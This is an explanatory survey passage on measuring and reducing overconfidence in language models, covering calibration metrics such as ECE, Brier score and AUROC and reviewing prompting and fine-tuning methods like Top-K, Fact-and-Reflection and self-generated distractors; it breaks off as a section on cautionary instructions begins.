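# Prompting Language Models to Be Less Overconfident

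## What overconfidence is and how calibration is measured

A language model is overconfident when the confidence it expresses in its answers is higher than the share of those answers that are correct. Suppose a user asks a chatbot who the third president of the United States was, and it answers James Monroe with 95% confidence. The correct answer is Thomas Jefferson. One error doesn't show that the chatbot is overconfident, because answers given with 95% confidence should be wrong about one time in twenty. The chatbot is overconfident if, over many questions, those answers are wrong much more often than that.

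Tests on large sets of questions mostly find that language models are overconfident. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on several sets of questions. On average, the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, some of them newer, to follow each answer with a confidence rating, given as a whole number from 0 to 100. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at 100 for 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those answers were right.

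People who cannot check a model's answer use its confidence to decide whether to rely on it, and software uses that confidence to decide which answers to send to a person or a stronger model. Developers can try to reduce overconfidence by retraining the model, but someone using a chat window can only change the prompt, for instance by asking for caution or warning that a wrong answer will lose points. Testing whether such a prompt works requires a definition of the model's confidence and a way to score it against whether the answers were right.

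### Stated confidence, token probabilities and P(True)

Stated confidence is the certainty a model expresses in its output. It can be a percentage, as in the Monroe example, or a phrase from a fixed scale. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) offered models seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" and scored them as 0, 0.17, 0.33 and so on up to 1. Stated confidence can also be a hedge, or wording that marks an answer as uncertain. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, give the example "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure", said of Barack Obama. When not prompted to express uncertainty, the five GPT and Gemini models in that study produced no hedges, even on questions where repeated sampling gave conflicting answers.

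Hedges are hard to score because someone has to convert them into numbers. For *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked ten speakers of each of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that a given wording suggested. In English, the two bounds averaged 39% and 61%, so a typical expression spans more than twenty percentage points. Italian and Hindi speakers also read the least certain expressions as more confident than speakers of the other languages did. Any calibration figure for hedges therefore depends partly on the numbers assigned to them.

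Percentages are less exact than they look. In Dai and Wang's tests, each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available numbers, and its three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its reports. The models chose 90, 95 and 100 far more often than any other number.

Token probabilities are another signal of a model's confidence. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then picking one. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" at the point where the answer is due, without asking the model how certain it is. Many commercial services do not expose these probabilities. Token probabilities are also hard to use for free-form answers, where "Washington" and "George Washington" split the probability of a single answer. Michael and colleagues ran into another problem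 when the model reasons before answering. Once it has written that the answer should be C, the probability of the token "C" is high because the text already contains the conclusion.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced a measure that sits between the two, called P(True). The model first answers a question. A second prompt then shows the question with the proposed answer and asks whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False. The researcher ignores which option the model would pick and reads the probability it gives to "True". Some later work, such as Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, divides this by the combined probability of "True" and "False", so that stray tokens do not matter:

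P(True) = p("True") / [p("True") + p("False")]

P(True) puts a question about correctness to the model, like stated confidence, but takes the reply from the token probabilities.

These signals do not always agree. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested five Qwen2.5 models with at most 7 billion parameters. The models were asked to give a number from 0 to 100, to pick one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and to choose between answering and passing when a wrong answer lost points. The number had a rank correlation of 0.13 with the label and −0.07 with the choice to answer, where 1 would mean the same ordering of questions and 0 no relation. The models stated 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, and in about a quarter of those they then chose to pass. Larger models may well be more consistent,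 but the result is a reason to be careful with any finding based on a single way of asking for confidence.

### The measures

Take N questions. Write cᵢ for the model's confidence on question i, as a number from 0 to 1, and zᵢ for the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The simplest measure is the overconfidence gap:

Overconfidence gap = mean of cᵢ − mean of zᵢ

Overconfidence can be measured as mean confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident model and negative for an underconfident one. Michael and colleagues, who borrow this measure from psychology, get 0.88 − 0.79 = 0.09 for their eleven models.

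Calibration is a stricter requirement. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, those it gives 60% are right 60% of the time, and so on. To check this, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, commonly ten bins each a tenth of the scale wide. They compare mean confidence with accuracy in every bin and average the differences, giving more weight to fuller bins. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

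ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accₖ − confₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, accₖ the share of them that are right, and confₖ their mean confidence.

A reliability diagram plots the same comparison, with confidence on the horizontal axis, accuracy on the vertical axis, and one point for each bin. For a perfectly calibrated model, every point falls on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, because accuracy is lower than confidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

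The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − zᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. A model that assigns 50% confidence to every answer scores 0.25 whatever its accuracy. The score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, so a wrong answer at 95% confidence adds 0.9025 to the sum of squared errors, while one at 60% adds 0.36.

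Discrimination is the ability of a confidence figure to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. There is an easier way to think of it than as an area. Pair every right answer with every wrong answer, and count the pairs in which the right answer carries the higher confidence. A tie counts as half, in the formulation that *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) uses:

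AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × ties) / all pairs

An AUROC of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence levels, so a model that assigned 99% to all its right answers and 98% to all its wrong ones would have an AUROC of 1.

These measures compare confidence with the truth, whereas faithful calibration compares the certainty of a model's wording with its internal uncertainty, whether or not the answer is right. Yona and colleagues estimate that uncertainty by sampling twenty more answers to the same question and taking the share that do not contradict the original. They define decisiveness as the probability a reader would assign to the claim from its wording alone. Faithfulness is one minus the average difference between decisiveness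 and that share. If half of the samples contradict "1961", a flat statement that Obama was born in 1961 scores 1 − |1 − 0.5| = 0.5, even though the date is correct.

### One model, scored three ways

An invented example shows how the main measures can differ. A model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, giving the same answers in each of three cases. In case (a), it states 90% confidence every time. In case (b), a new prompt makes it state 70% every time. In case (c), it states 95% on 50 of the answers, 48 of which are right, and 45% on the other 50, 22 of which are right.

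| Measure | (a) always 90% | (b) always 70% | (c) 95% or 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence gap | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.81 |

In case (a), all the answers fall into one bin, so the ECE is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20. For the Brier score, each of the 70 right answers contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of the 30 wrong ones contributes 0.9² = 0.81, for a total of 25, or 0.25 per question. Every right answer has the same confidence as every wrong one, so the AUROC is 0.5.

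In case (b), confidence equals accuracy, so the ECE drops to zero and the single point in the reliability diagram moves onto the diagonal. The Brier score improves to (70 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.49) / 100 = 0.21, but every pair is still a tie.

In case (c), 96% of the answers given 95% confidence are right, as are 44% of those given 45%. Each bin is off by one point, so the ECE is 0.01. Pairing each of the 70 right answers with each of the 30 wrong ones gives 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,344 pairs, and the two are tied in 712. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (1,344 + 356) / 2,100 = 0.81. The squared differences add up to 14.25 over the 100 answers, so the Brier score is about 0.14.

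A user may have time to check only half of the answers. In case (b), the ECE is perfect, but the confidence scores don't show which answers are more likely to be wrong, so the user has to pick at random and can expect to find 15 of the 30 mistakes. In case (c), the user can check the 50 answers marked 45% and find 28 mistakes. A prompt can lower a model's confidence without making that confidence more informative.

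The Brier score registers both, and a formula from weather forecasting separates them:

Brier score = uncertainty + reliability − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on accuracy, so it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in all three cases. Reliability, despite its name, measures calibration error, the average squared difference between confidence and accuracy in each group of answers. Resolution measures how much the groups' accuracies vary around the overall accuracy. The score in case (a) is 0.21 + 0.04 − 0 = 0.25. Case (b) has no calibration error, so its score is 0.21. Case (c) has almost no calibration error, and its resolution of 0.0676 is subtracted from the score. This reduction is the only improvement in the example that comes from identifying which answers are doubtful.

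Real data also show that a confidence measure can have a lower ECE but a worse Brier score. Ghosh and colleagues compared recalibrated stated confidence with the agreement among ten sampled answers, on 842 questions where both were available. Stated confidence had the lower ECE (0.037 against 0.070). But its resolution was half as large (0.032 against 0.064) and its Brier score was worse (0.171 against 0.147), because it stayed close to the models' overall accuracy whatever the question.

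Training can produce this result too. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained the open model Qwen3-8B with a reward for right answers minus the squared error of its stated confidence. The ECE fell during training, but the AUROC did not rise. The model kept stating the same few confidence values and changed how often it used each until the average was about right. Kadavath and colleagues saw a similar pattern with prompting alone, where adding worked examples to the P(True) prompt improved calibration more than the AUROC.

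### Weaknesses of ECE

Papers on overconfidence rely heavily on ECE, but its value depends on how the researcher draws the bins. If all 100 answers of case (c) go into one bin, mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so the ECE is 0 instead of 0.01. The effect can be much larger when a model's confidence values cluster, because moving a boundary slightly then moves many answers into a different bin. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, Dai and Wang report an ECE of 0.082 with ten bins of equal width and 0.051 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers. (Their tables disagree in some cells, so the direction of this difference is more reliable than its exact size.) In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, a classifier reading the models' internal states had an ECE of 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten.

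The number of bins does not always affect ECE much. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a study of calibration across languages, recomputed its figures with different numbers of bins, and Llama 3's ECE outside English stayed between 22.8% and 23.3% with ten or more bins. Still, an ECE computed with equal-width bins, as in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' paper, is not strictly comparable with one computed with the same number of predictions in each bin, as in Kadavath and colleagues' paper.

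*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that ECE estimates are also statistically biased. For example, if a perfectly calibrated model gives 75% confidence to each of the ten answers in a small bin, it cannot get exactly seven and a half right, so the bin shows an error of at least 0.05 by chance alone.

Because the formula takes absolute values, ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Suppose the model with 70 right answers states 50% every time. Its ECE is 0.20 and its Brier score 0.25, exactly as in case (a), yet it is underconfident, and prompting it to be more cautious would make its calibration worse. Only the overconfidence gap, now −0.20, distinguishes the two cases. But in the gap, errors in opposite directions cancel. A model that states 90% on half of the questions and 50% on the other half, and gets 70% right in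 each half, has a gap of zero and an ECE of 0.20. This matters in practice because models tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

The most important fault of ECE for judging prompts is that a uniform shift in confidence can easily lower it. Subtracting 20 points from every stated confidence turns case (a) into case (b). Matta and colleagues describe the extreme version, a model that always states its overall accuracy. Its calibration error is zero, but its stated confidence gives no information about any particular question. A model that always states 70% would also be miscalibrated on any set of questions where its accuracy isn't 70%.

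If a prompt lowers every confidence figure by the same amount s and leaves the answers unchanged, the Brier score changes by s² − 2s × gap. The score improves most when s equals the gap, and the improvement is then gap². In the example, that is 0.20² = 0.04, the difference between 0.25 and 0.21. Any larger improvement on the same answers has to come from something other than a uniform shift. The AUROC is a quicker way to check for this, because a uniform shift cannot change the ranking of the answers by confidence.

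The Brier score depends on how hard the questions are, through its uncertainty term. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Llama 3 had its worst ECE in Chinese, 41.9%, but nearly its best Brier score outside English. Most of its Chinese answers were wrong, and a model that is nearly always wrong can have a low Brier score with only moderately low confidence. Comparing Brier scores is therefore risky unless the questions and the accuracy are the same.

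### Cave rate and correction rate

Pushback is a user message that disputes the model's answer, with or without a reason. Two rates describe how a model responds to it. The cave rate is the share of initially right answers that the model abandons for wrong ones. The correction rate is the share of initially wrong answers that it replaces with right ones. Replacing one wrong answer with another counts toward neither rate.

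Let a user dispute all 100 answers of the model in the example. If it gives up 21 of its 70 right answers for wrong ones, its cave rate is 30%. If it repairs 12 of its 30 wrong answers, its correction rate is 40%. The second figure is higher, and yet the model ends with 61 right answers where it began with 70. In general:

Accuracy after pushback = accuracy × (1 − cave rate) + (1 − accuracy) × correction rate

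To break even, the correction rate has to be 2.33 times the cave rate at 70% accuracy and nine times the cave rate at 90% accuracy. A single figure for how often a model changes its mind would mix corrections with caves, and it would not distinguish a model that responds to good reasons from one that gives way to anybody.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A base model has only been trained to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. Developers turn it into an assistant through instruction tuning, which trains it further on examples of requests and good responses. They commonly add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's preferences between answers scores the assistant's output. Much of the overconfidence seems to arise during these later steps, together called post-training.

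Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of six open models (two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3) on MMLU. They measured confidence from the token probabilities of the four answer letters. Tuning raised average accuracy from 68.1% to 71.8%. It also raised the ECE by 13.1 points, from about 0.06 to 0.19, and the Brier score by 6.5 points. Putting the questions in the chat format that the tuned models normally use added another 2.7 points of ECE. The researchers attribute part of the chat format's effect to models rating an answer higher when it appears as their own.

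ECE rose in all six models, but by very different amounts. It went from 0.057 to 0.080 in the larger Llama model and from 0.062 to 0.384 in the smallest Gemma model. Without that Gemma model, the average rise is about 9 points. The ECE here covers all four options of every question, not just the one the model chose. If the four probabilities sum to one, they average 0.25, which is also the share of options that are right, so an overconfidence gap over all the options would always be zero. The higher ECE reflects probabilities that have become too extreme, too high for the option the model favours and too low for the rest.

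Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work on the causes of overconfidence. Leng and colleagues (2025) found that reward models often give higher scores to confident-sounding responses whether or not they are correct, so RLHF trains the assistant to sound sure. Xiao and colleagues (2025) blame "preference collapse", in which optimising for the answer people prefer makes the model assign it too much probability and too little to alternatives that might be right. Both accounts are plausible, but the comparison of finished models cannot distinguish between them because it does not separate the effects of different post-training steps.

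An older result suggests that the damage may be fairly shallow. Kadavath and colleagues found that one of Anthropic's early RLHF models looked badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Raising the temperature to 2.5, which flattens all the probabilities without changing which option ranks first, largely corrected this on three tests. Terranova and colleagues likewise report that tuning worsened the calibration of token probabilities but improved their discrimination, meaning how well they separate right answers from wrong ones.

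The two 2026 studies reached different results on stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuned models were worse here too. When asked for percentages, the base models had an average ECE of 0.39, compared with 0.61 for the tuned models in chat format. Terranova and colleagues found that tuning consistently improved the calibration of confidence expressed in words or numbers. What the models were asked to rate may explain part of the difference. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had them rate each of the four options in turn, as if each were the answer given. Three of the four are wrong, so a model that rates almost everything highly scores very badly. It would score much better if it rated only the answers it had chosen.

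## Asking for several candidate answers before a confidence score

Post-training tends to distort token probabilities, and many commercial services hide them, so researchers in 2023 tried asking chatbots directly how sure they were. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B Chat on factual questions. They used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and all 817 from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The models are long obsolete, but researchers still use the prompts as a baseline.

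The basic prompt asked only for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. Tian and colleagues compared that probability with two estimates based on sampling, P(True) and the share of ten sampled answers that agreed on the most common one. Stated confidence was often better calibrated. On TriviaQA, GPT-3.5 had an ECE of 0.068 with stated confidence, 0.140 with sample agreement and 0.164 with P(True). On SciQ, GPT-3.5's ECE was only slightly lower with stated confidence than with sample agreement (0.234 against 0.256), and Claude 1's was higher (0.265 against 0.216).

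### The Top-K prompt

The change that helped most came from psychology. Tian and colleagues cite experiments from the 1980s by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston on "considering the opposite", as evidence that people become less overconfident when they think about alternative answers before responding. To get a similar effect, they asked the model for its K best guesses, with a probability for each, and took the guess with the highest probability as its answer. Later papers call this the Top-K prompt. It changed the ECE of the two GPT models as follows:

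| Questions | GPT-3.5, one guess | Two guesses | Four guesses | GPT-4, one guess | Two guesses | Four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.054 | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.041 |
| SciQ | 0.234 | 0.132 | 0.065 | 0.201 | 0.140 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.389 | 0.361 | 0.203 | 0.350 | 0.315 | 0.198 |

Normally only one answer to a factual question is right, so the probabilities of competing guesses should add up to no more than 1. A model that gives its second guess 20% has at most 80% left for its first. Asking for several guesses doesn't tell the model that its confidence should be lower, as an instruction to be cautious does. Calibration improved greatly where the model was badly overconfident. On TriviaQA, where GPT-4 was already well calibrated, asking for four guesses slightly increased its expected calibration error (ECE).

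Much of the improvement seems to come from lower confidence overall. Tian and colleagues also rescaled each set of confidence scores using a single number fitted on a fifth of the questions. With one guess, this reduced GPT-3.5's ECE on SciQ from 0.234 to 0.084, close to the rescaled 0.051 with four guesses. The rescaled Brier scores were almost equal, at 0.214 and 0.209. For GPT-4 on SciQ, four guesses gave a worse rescaled Brier score than one (0.185 against 0.165). The prompt is still useful to someone who has no graded answers and so can't do this rescaling, but it gives them little help in finding the wrong answers.

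Small changes in format also affected calibration. When GPT-3.5 gave a single answer to each SciQ question, its ECE was 0.234 if it stated its probability in the same turn and 0.340 if it did so in a second turn.

### A less favourable test

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, reached a much more negative conclusion about stated confidence. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 70B on eight datasets, including school mathematics, date calculations, professional law and business ethics. When asked only for an answer and a confidence percentage, the models had average ECEs ranging from 0.18 for GPT-4 to 0.52 for GPT-3. Most of the percentages were between 80 and 100. GPT-4's average AUROC was only 0.63, and the other models' averages were between 0.51 and 0.56, little better than chance.

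They then tried four other prompts:

- **Chain of thought** asks the model to reason step by step before giving its answer and confidence.
- **Self-probing** shows the question and the proposed answer to the model in a new chat and asks how likely the answer is to be correct.
- **Multi-step** asks for a confidence in each step of the reasoning, and the researcher multiplies the figures. Five steps at 95% each give 0.95⁵, or 77%.
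- **Top-K** is the prompt from Tian and colleagues.

The following averages for GPT-3.5 come from the paper's results on five of the datasets. The paper reports self-probing only in a chart. The last column adds accuracy and ECE, which gives the highest possible mean confidence because the overconfidence gap cannot exceed the ECE.

| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Mean confidence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
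| Plain | 51% | 0.41 | 0.58 | 92% |
| Chain of thought | 67% | 0.24 | 0.55 | 91% |
| Multi-step | 64% | 0.24 | 0.60 | 88% |
| Top-K | 45% | 0.18 | 0.65 | 63% |

Chain of thought cut the ECE by making the answers more accurate. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 28% to 80% and the ECE fell from 0.66 to 0.10, while confidence stayed around 90%. On business ethics, where reasoning lowered accuracy from 67% to 61%, the ECE rose from 0.23 to 0.30. The effect of accuracy is even clearer for GPT-4 on GSM8K. It got 93.6% of the problems right and had an ECE of only 0.064, even though it stated the same 100% confidence for its right and wrong answers.

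Top-K had a lower ECE than the plain prompt because GPT-3.5 stated much lower confidence. Xiong and colleagues attribute this reduction, too, mainly to accuracy, but Top-K was less accurate than the plain prompt on four of the five datasets and equal on the fifth. The paper's tables give different values for two of the Top-K results, and the less favourable values would raise its average ECE to 0.25. Even then, mean confidence would have been at most 70%. Top-K also had the highest AUROC of the four prompts in the table, so on these harder questions its confidence scores did add some information about which answers were correct.

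No prompt was best in every case. Top-K did best on GPT-3.5, while self-probing gave the most consistent improvement on GPT-4, where all the gains were smaller. Repeated sampling was better for finding errors than any single reply. When Xiong and colleagues sampled five chain-of-thought answers from GPT-3.5 and used their agreement as the confidence score, the average AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.73.

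### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Unlike the later team, Tian and colleagues asked whether stated confidence was better calibrated than the alternatives. It can be better calibrated and still be far too high. Their results with one guess include an ECE of 0.389 for GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, as bad as many of the figures in the later paper.

The two studies also used different tasks. Tian and colleagues tested factual recall and warn that their findings might not hold for reasoning. In the other study, the plain prompt told the model to give no explanation, even for mathematics problems that take several steps. GPT-3.5 got most of these problems wrong but was still about 94% confident. The measures differ too. The "AUC" that Tian and colleagues report in *Just Ask for Calibration* tracks how accurate a model is when it answers only the questions it is most confident about. It rises with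 overall accuracy, so GPT-4's score of 0.937 on TriviaQA is not comparable with an AUROC of 0.63.

A small recent experiment supports the task-based explanation. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked models from two families 100 TriviaQA questions. After the researchers corrected errors in the benchmark, plain stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. These figures are imprecise because the models made only nine and eight mistakes. Rewording the confidence question while keeping the answer fixed changed the stated confidence by 0.043 to 0.084 on average.

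Both 2023 studies found that Top-K reduced overconfidence. In later tests with medical images, variants of Top-K were the only prompts that helped.

### Fact-and-Reflection prompting

Thinking of alternatives is one way to avoid fixing on the first answer that comes to mind. Another is to collect several relevant facts before reasoning from any of them. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models*, built a prompt on this idea, which they took from research on anchoring, people's tendency to rely too much on the first information they receive. For a question about what Jamaican people speak, it works as follows:

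1. The prompt asks what facts the model needs to answer the question. The model writes that Jamaicans typically speak English and that Jamaican Creole is also common.
2. The prompt asks for the sources of these facts, and the model lists some web pages.
3. The prompt asks for the model's reasoning from the facts. The model concludes that there are two languages.
4. The prompt asks for a final answer, and the model writes "English and Creole".

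The researchers then measured the model's confidence with all of this text still in the prompt. On yes-or-no reasoning questions and factual questions, GPT-3's ECE fell from 0.303 with a standard prompt to 0.228. The paper reports a reduction of 23.5%, although these figures give nearly 25%. Three open models with 13 billion parameters also improved. Vicuna's ECE, for example, fell from 0.194 to 0.111.

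The headline figure averages the ECE of token probabilities and of P(True). It excludes stated confidence, which Zhao and colleagues left out of the main comparison after finding that it had the worst ECE of the three. Their charts show that the prompt lowered stated confidence, but the model remained overconfident.

The result also depends heavily on wording. Replacing the final "Answer:" with "Explain and Answer:" raised the ECE from 0.228 to 0.274, erasing more than half of the improvement. Prompting only for the necessary facts gave an ECE of 0.264, while an older prompt to "generate some knowledge" gave 0.330, which is worse than the standard prompt. These two requests are nearly the same, so it is hard to credit the improvement to separating facts from reasoning.

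The model sometimes added a doubt to its answer, such as "there is not yet sufficient evidence", which may be a more useful effect. It did this in 8.8% of cases, compared with 3.9% under chain of thought. Answers with doubts were right 25% of the time, and answers without them 67%. Under chain of thought, the figures were 60% and 70%, so a doubt was a much weaker sign that the answer was wrong.

### Wrong options supplied in the prompt

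A model asked for four guesses has to think of the alternatives itself, but in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) supplied them. For each question, GPT-4o-mini wrote three plausible wrong answers, known as distractors. The tested model then saw the distractors and the right answer in random order, and the prompt guaranteed that one option was correct. Nine models answered questions from three datasets both with and without the options.

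Almost all of the improvement in calibration came from making the questions easier, and hardly any from lower confidence. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.450 to 0.037, but its accuracy also rose from 35% to 73% because the open questions had become multiple-choice. Adding accuracy and ECE again gives an upper limit for mean confidence of 80% without the options and 77% with them. The 38-point rise in accuracy is nearly as large as the 41-point fall in ECE. For GPT-4o-mini, accuracy rose 39 points and ECE fell 43.

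Guessing explains part of the higher accuracy. If GPT-4o had answered the same 35% of questions correctly and guessed at random on the rest, it would have scored 51%. The remaining 22 points must come from recognising the right answer or ruling out wrong ones.

On the easier TriviaQA questions, the options made GPT-4o's ECE worse, from 0.071 to 0.083. Chhikara suggests that multiple choice inflated its confidence, but at least some of the error must have been underconfidence. GPT-4o got 95.6% of these questions right, so if all of its calibration error had been overconfidence, its mean confidence would have been 103.9%, which is impossible. The likelier explanation is that its accuracy rose above its confidence, which changed little.

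The experiment is informative about multiple-choice questions, but it isn't a usable method for open-ended ones, because guaranteeing that the right answer is on the list requires already knowing it or having a source that contains it.

### Distractors that the model generates

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, avoid this problem by having the model write the alternatives. Their method, called DINCO, starts from the idea that a model which knows little about a topic tends to accept whatever claim the prompt contains. Such a model might give 60% confidence that the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and, in a separate chat, 60% that he was born in 1990. He can't have been born in both years, so the two figures should total at most 100%, and the excess shows that neither deserves much weight.

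The method therefore divides the confidence in the original answer by the total confidence in all the competing answers:

Normalized confidence = c₀ / max(1, c₀ + Σᵢ wᵢcᵢ)

Here c₀ is the confidence in the original answer and cᵢ is the confidence in distractor i, each obtained in a separate request. The weight wᵢ is low if distractor i repeats another distractor or does not contradict the original answer. A small separate language model estimates both. Taking the maximum with 1 prevents the method from raising confidence when all the distractors are implausible.

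Suppose the model gives 60% to 1980, 60% to 1990 and 30% to 1985, and each weight is 1. The total is 1.5, so the normalized confidence in 1980 is 0.6 / 1.5 = 40%. For a well-known person, the model might give 95% to the right year and 2% to each of two others. The total is then 0.99, so the formula divides by 1 and the confidence stays at 95%. The full method averages the normalized confidence with the agreement among sampled answers. If one in five sampled answers is 1980 in the first example, the final confidence is (40% + 20%) / 2 = 30%.

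This correction varies by question, so unlike a uniform shift, it can improve the ranking of the answers. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, normalization improved the ranking, raising the AUROC of P(True) from 0.817 to 0.853. It also reduced the ECE from 0.240 to 0.171. Including the agreement among samples as well brought the AUROC to 0.879 and the ECE to 0.097.

Separate requests matter because a model that lists all its guesses in one reply can use arithmetic to make the probabilities add up to 1, whatever it knows. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also tested Top-K with ten guesses. On SimpleQA, Top-K was better calibrated than P(True) for GPT-4.1 (an ECE of 0.338 against 0.547) but worse for Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.535 against 0.409).

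The better calibration takes about ten requests per question and depends on the model that checks for overlap. Without that check, the normalized scores for Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.358, worse than with no normalization. The method is also weaker without access to token probabilities, which people using a chat window don't have. In that setting, GPT-4.1's ECE on SimpleQA was 0.161, better than the 0.220 from sample agreement alone, but its AUROC was 0.605, against 0.750 for sample agreement. Asking the same question several times would therefore have been a better way to find the wrong answers.

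### Whether prompting is enough

All of these methods assume that a model can report its uncertainty if asked in the right way. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, argue that prompting alone is not enough. They tested Llama and Mistral models on MMLU questions with the answer options removed. Prompted confidence, whether a percentage or P(True), was poorly calibrated, and its ECE was no better in the more accurate models.

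Their alternative is to fine-tune the model. They graded its answers to a varied set of questions as right or wrong, then trained a small number of additional weights to predict the grade from the question and answer. About 1,000 graded examples were enough to beat the untrained methods, and adding more helped less after about 5,000. Even the weakest fine-tuned model, Llama 2 7B, had a much higher AUROC than the best prompted one.

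This is strong evidence against simply asking for a confidence figure, but weaker evidence against Top-K or distractors, which the main comparison did not include. Kapoor and colleagues also found that stated percentages, though poorly calibrated, separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the weaker forms of fine-tuning did. And users of commercial chatbots cannot fine-tune the model.

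Kapoor and colleagues report that trained confidence still works on unfamiliar questions. Their fine-tuned models performed about as well on social science as on other subjects, despite having seen almost no social science in training. In one control experiment, however, they kept the grades but replaced the model's answers with wrong ones, so that only the questions could help predict the grades. The resulting confidence was much worse than with the real answers, but still surprisingly good. This suggests that the model relies partly on a shortcut, learning which kinds of question it tends to get wrong.

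*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026) tests whether a model's trained confidence on a question is closer to its true accuracy or to its consistency, meaning how often it repeats the same answer. The researchers trained ten models on each of five datasets, with five runs each, and made this comparison on 38,581 questions. Confidence tracked accuracy on questions similar to at least one training question, but it tracked consistency on questions unlike any of them, whichever dataset the model had trained on.

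Consistency is a much weaker guide, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared consistency with correctness in twelve combinations of model and benchmark. The correlation was positive in all of them but never above 0.6. In one comparison, when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. In the TriviaQA experiment by Meyer and colleagues, one model made nine mistakes, and all three additional samples supported the wrong answer in four of them.

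A user can also measure consistency without any training by repeating the question. On unfamiliar questions, the main benefit of fine-tuning may therefore be that it gives the same signal in one reply. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) aimed for this by training Gemma 3 4B on 2,000 questions to state a confidence based on how often its sampled answers had been right. On new TriviaQA questions, the AUROC reached 0.774, but the model stated only 5% or 95% confidence, and its accuracy fell by 7.5 points.

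Training can still improve calibration on questions unlike the training data. In one test, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* added a stage of supervised training to reasoning models and measured confidence by combining several sampled answers with the confidence stated in each. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.176 to 0.097 on benchmarks like the training data and from 0.305 to 0.182 on others. Even after training, the error was nearly twice as large on the unfamiliar benchmarks. The case for fine-tuning over prompting is therefore strongest when developers can grade answers to the kinds of questions users will ask.

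## Telling the model to be cautious

Asking for several guesses lowers a model's stated confidence indirectly, but a user can also tell the model to be less confident. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SteerConf* on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Their seven sets of questions covered school mathematics (GSM8K), dates, counting objects, sports, professional law, business ethics, and yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer (StrategyQA).

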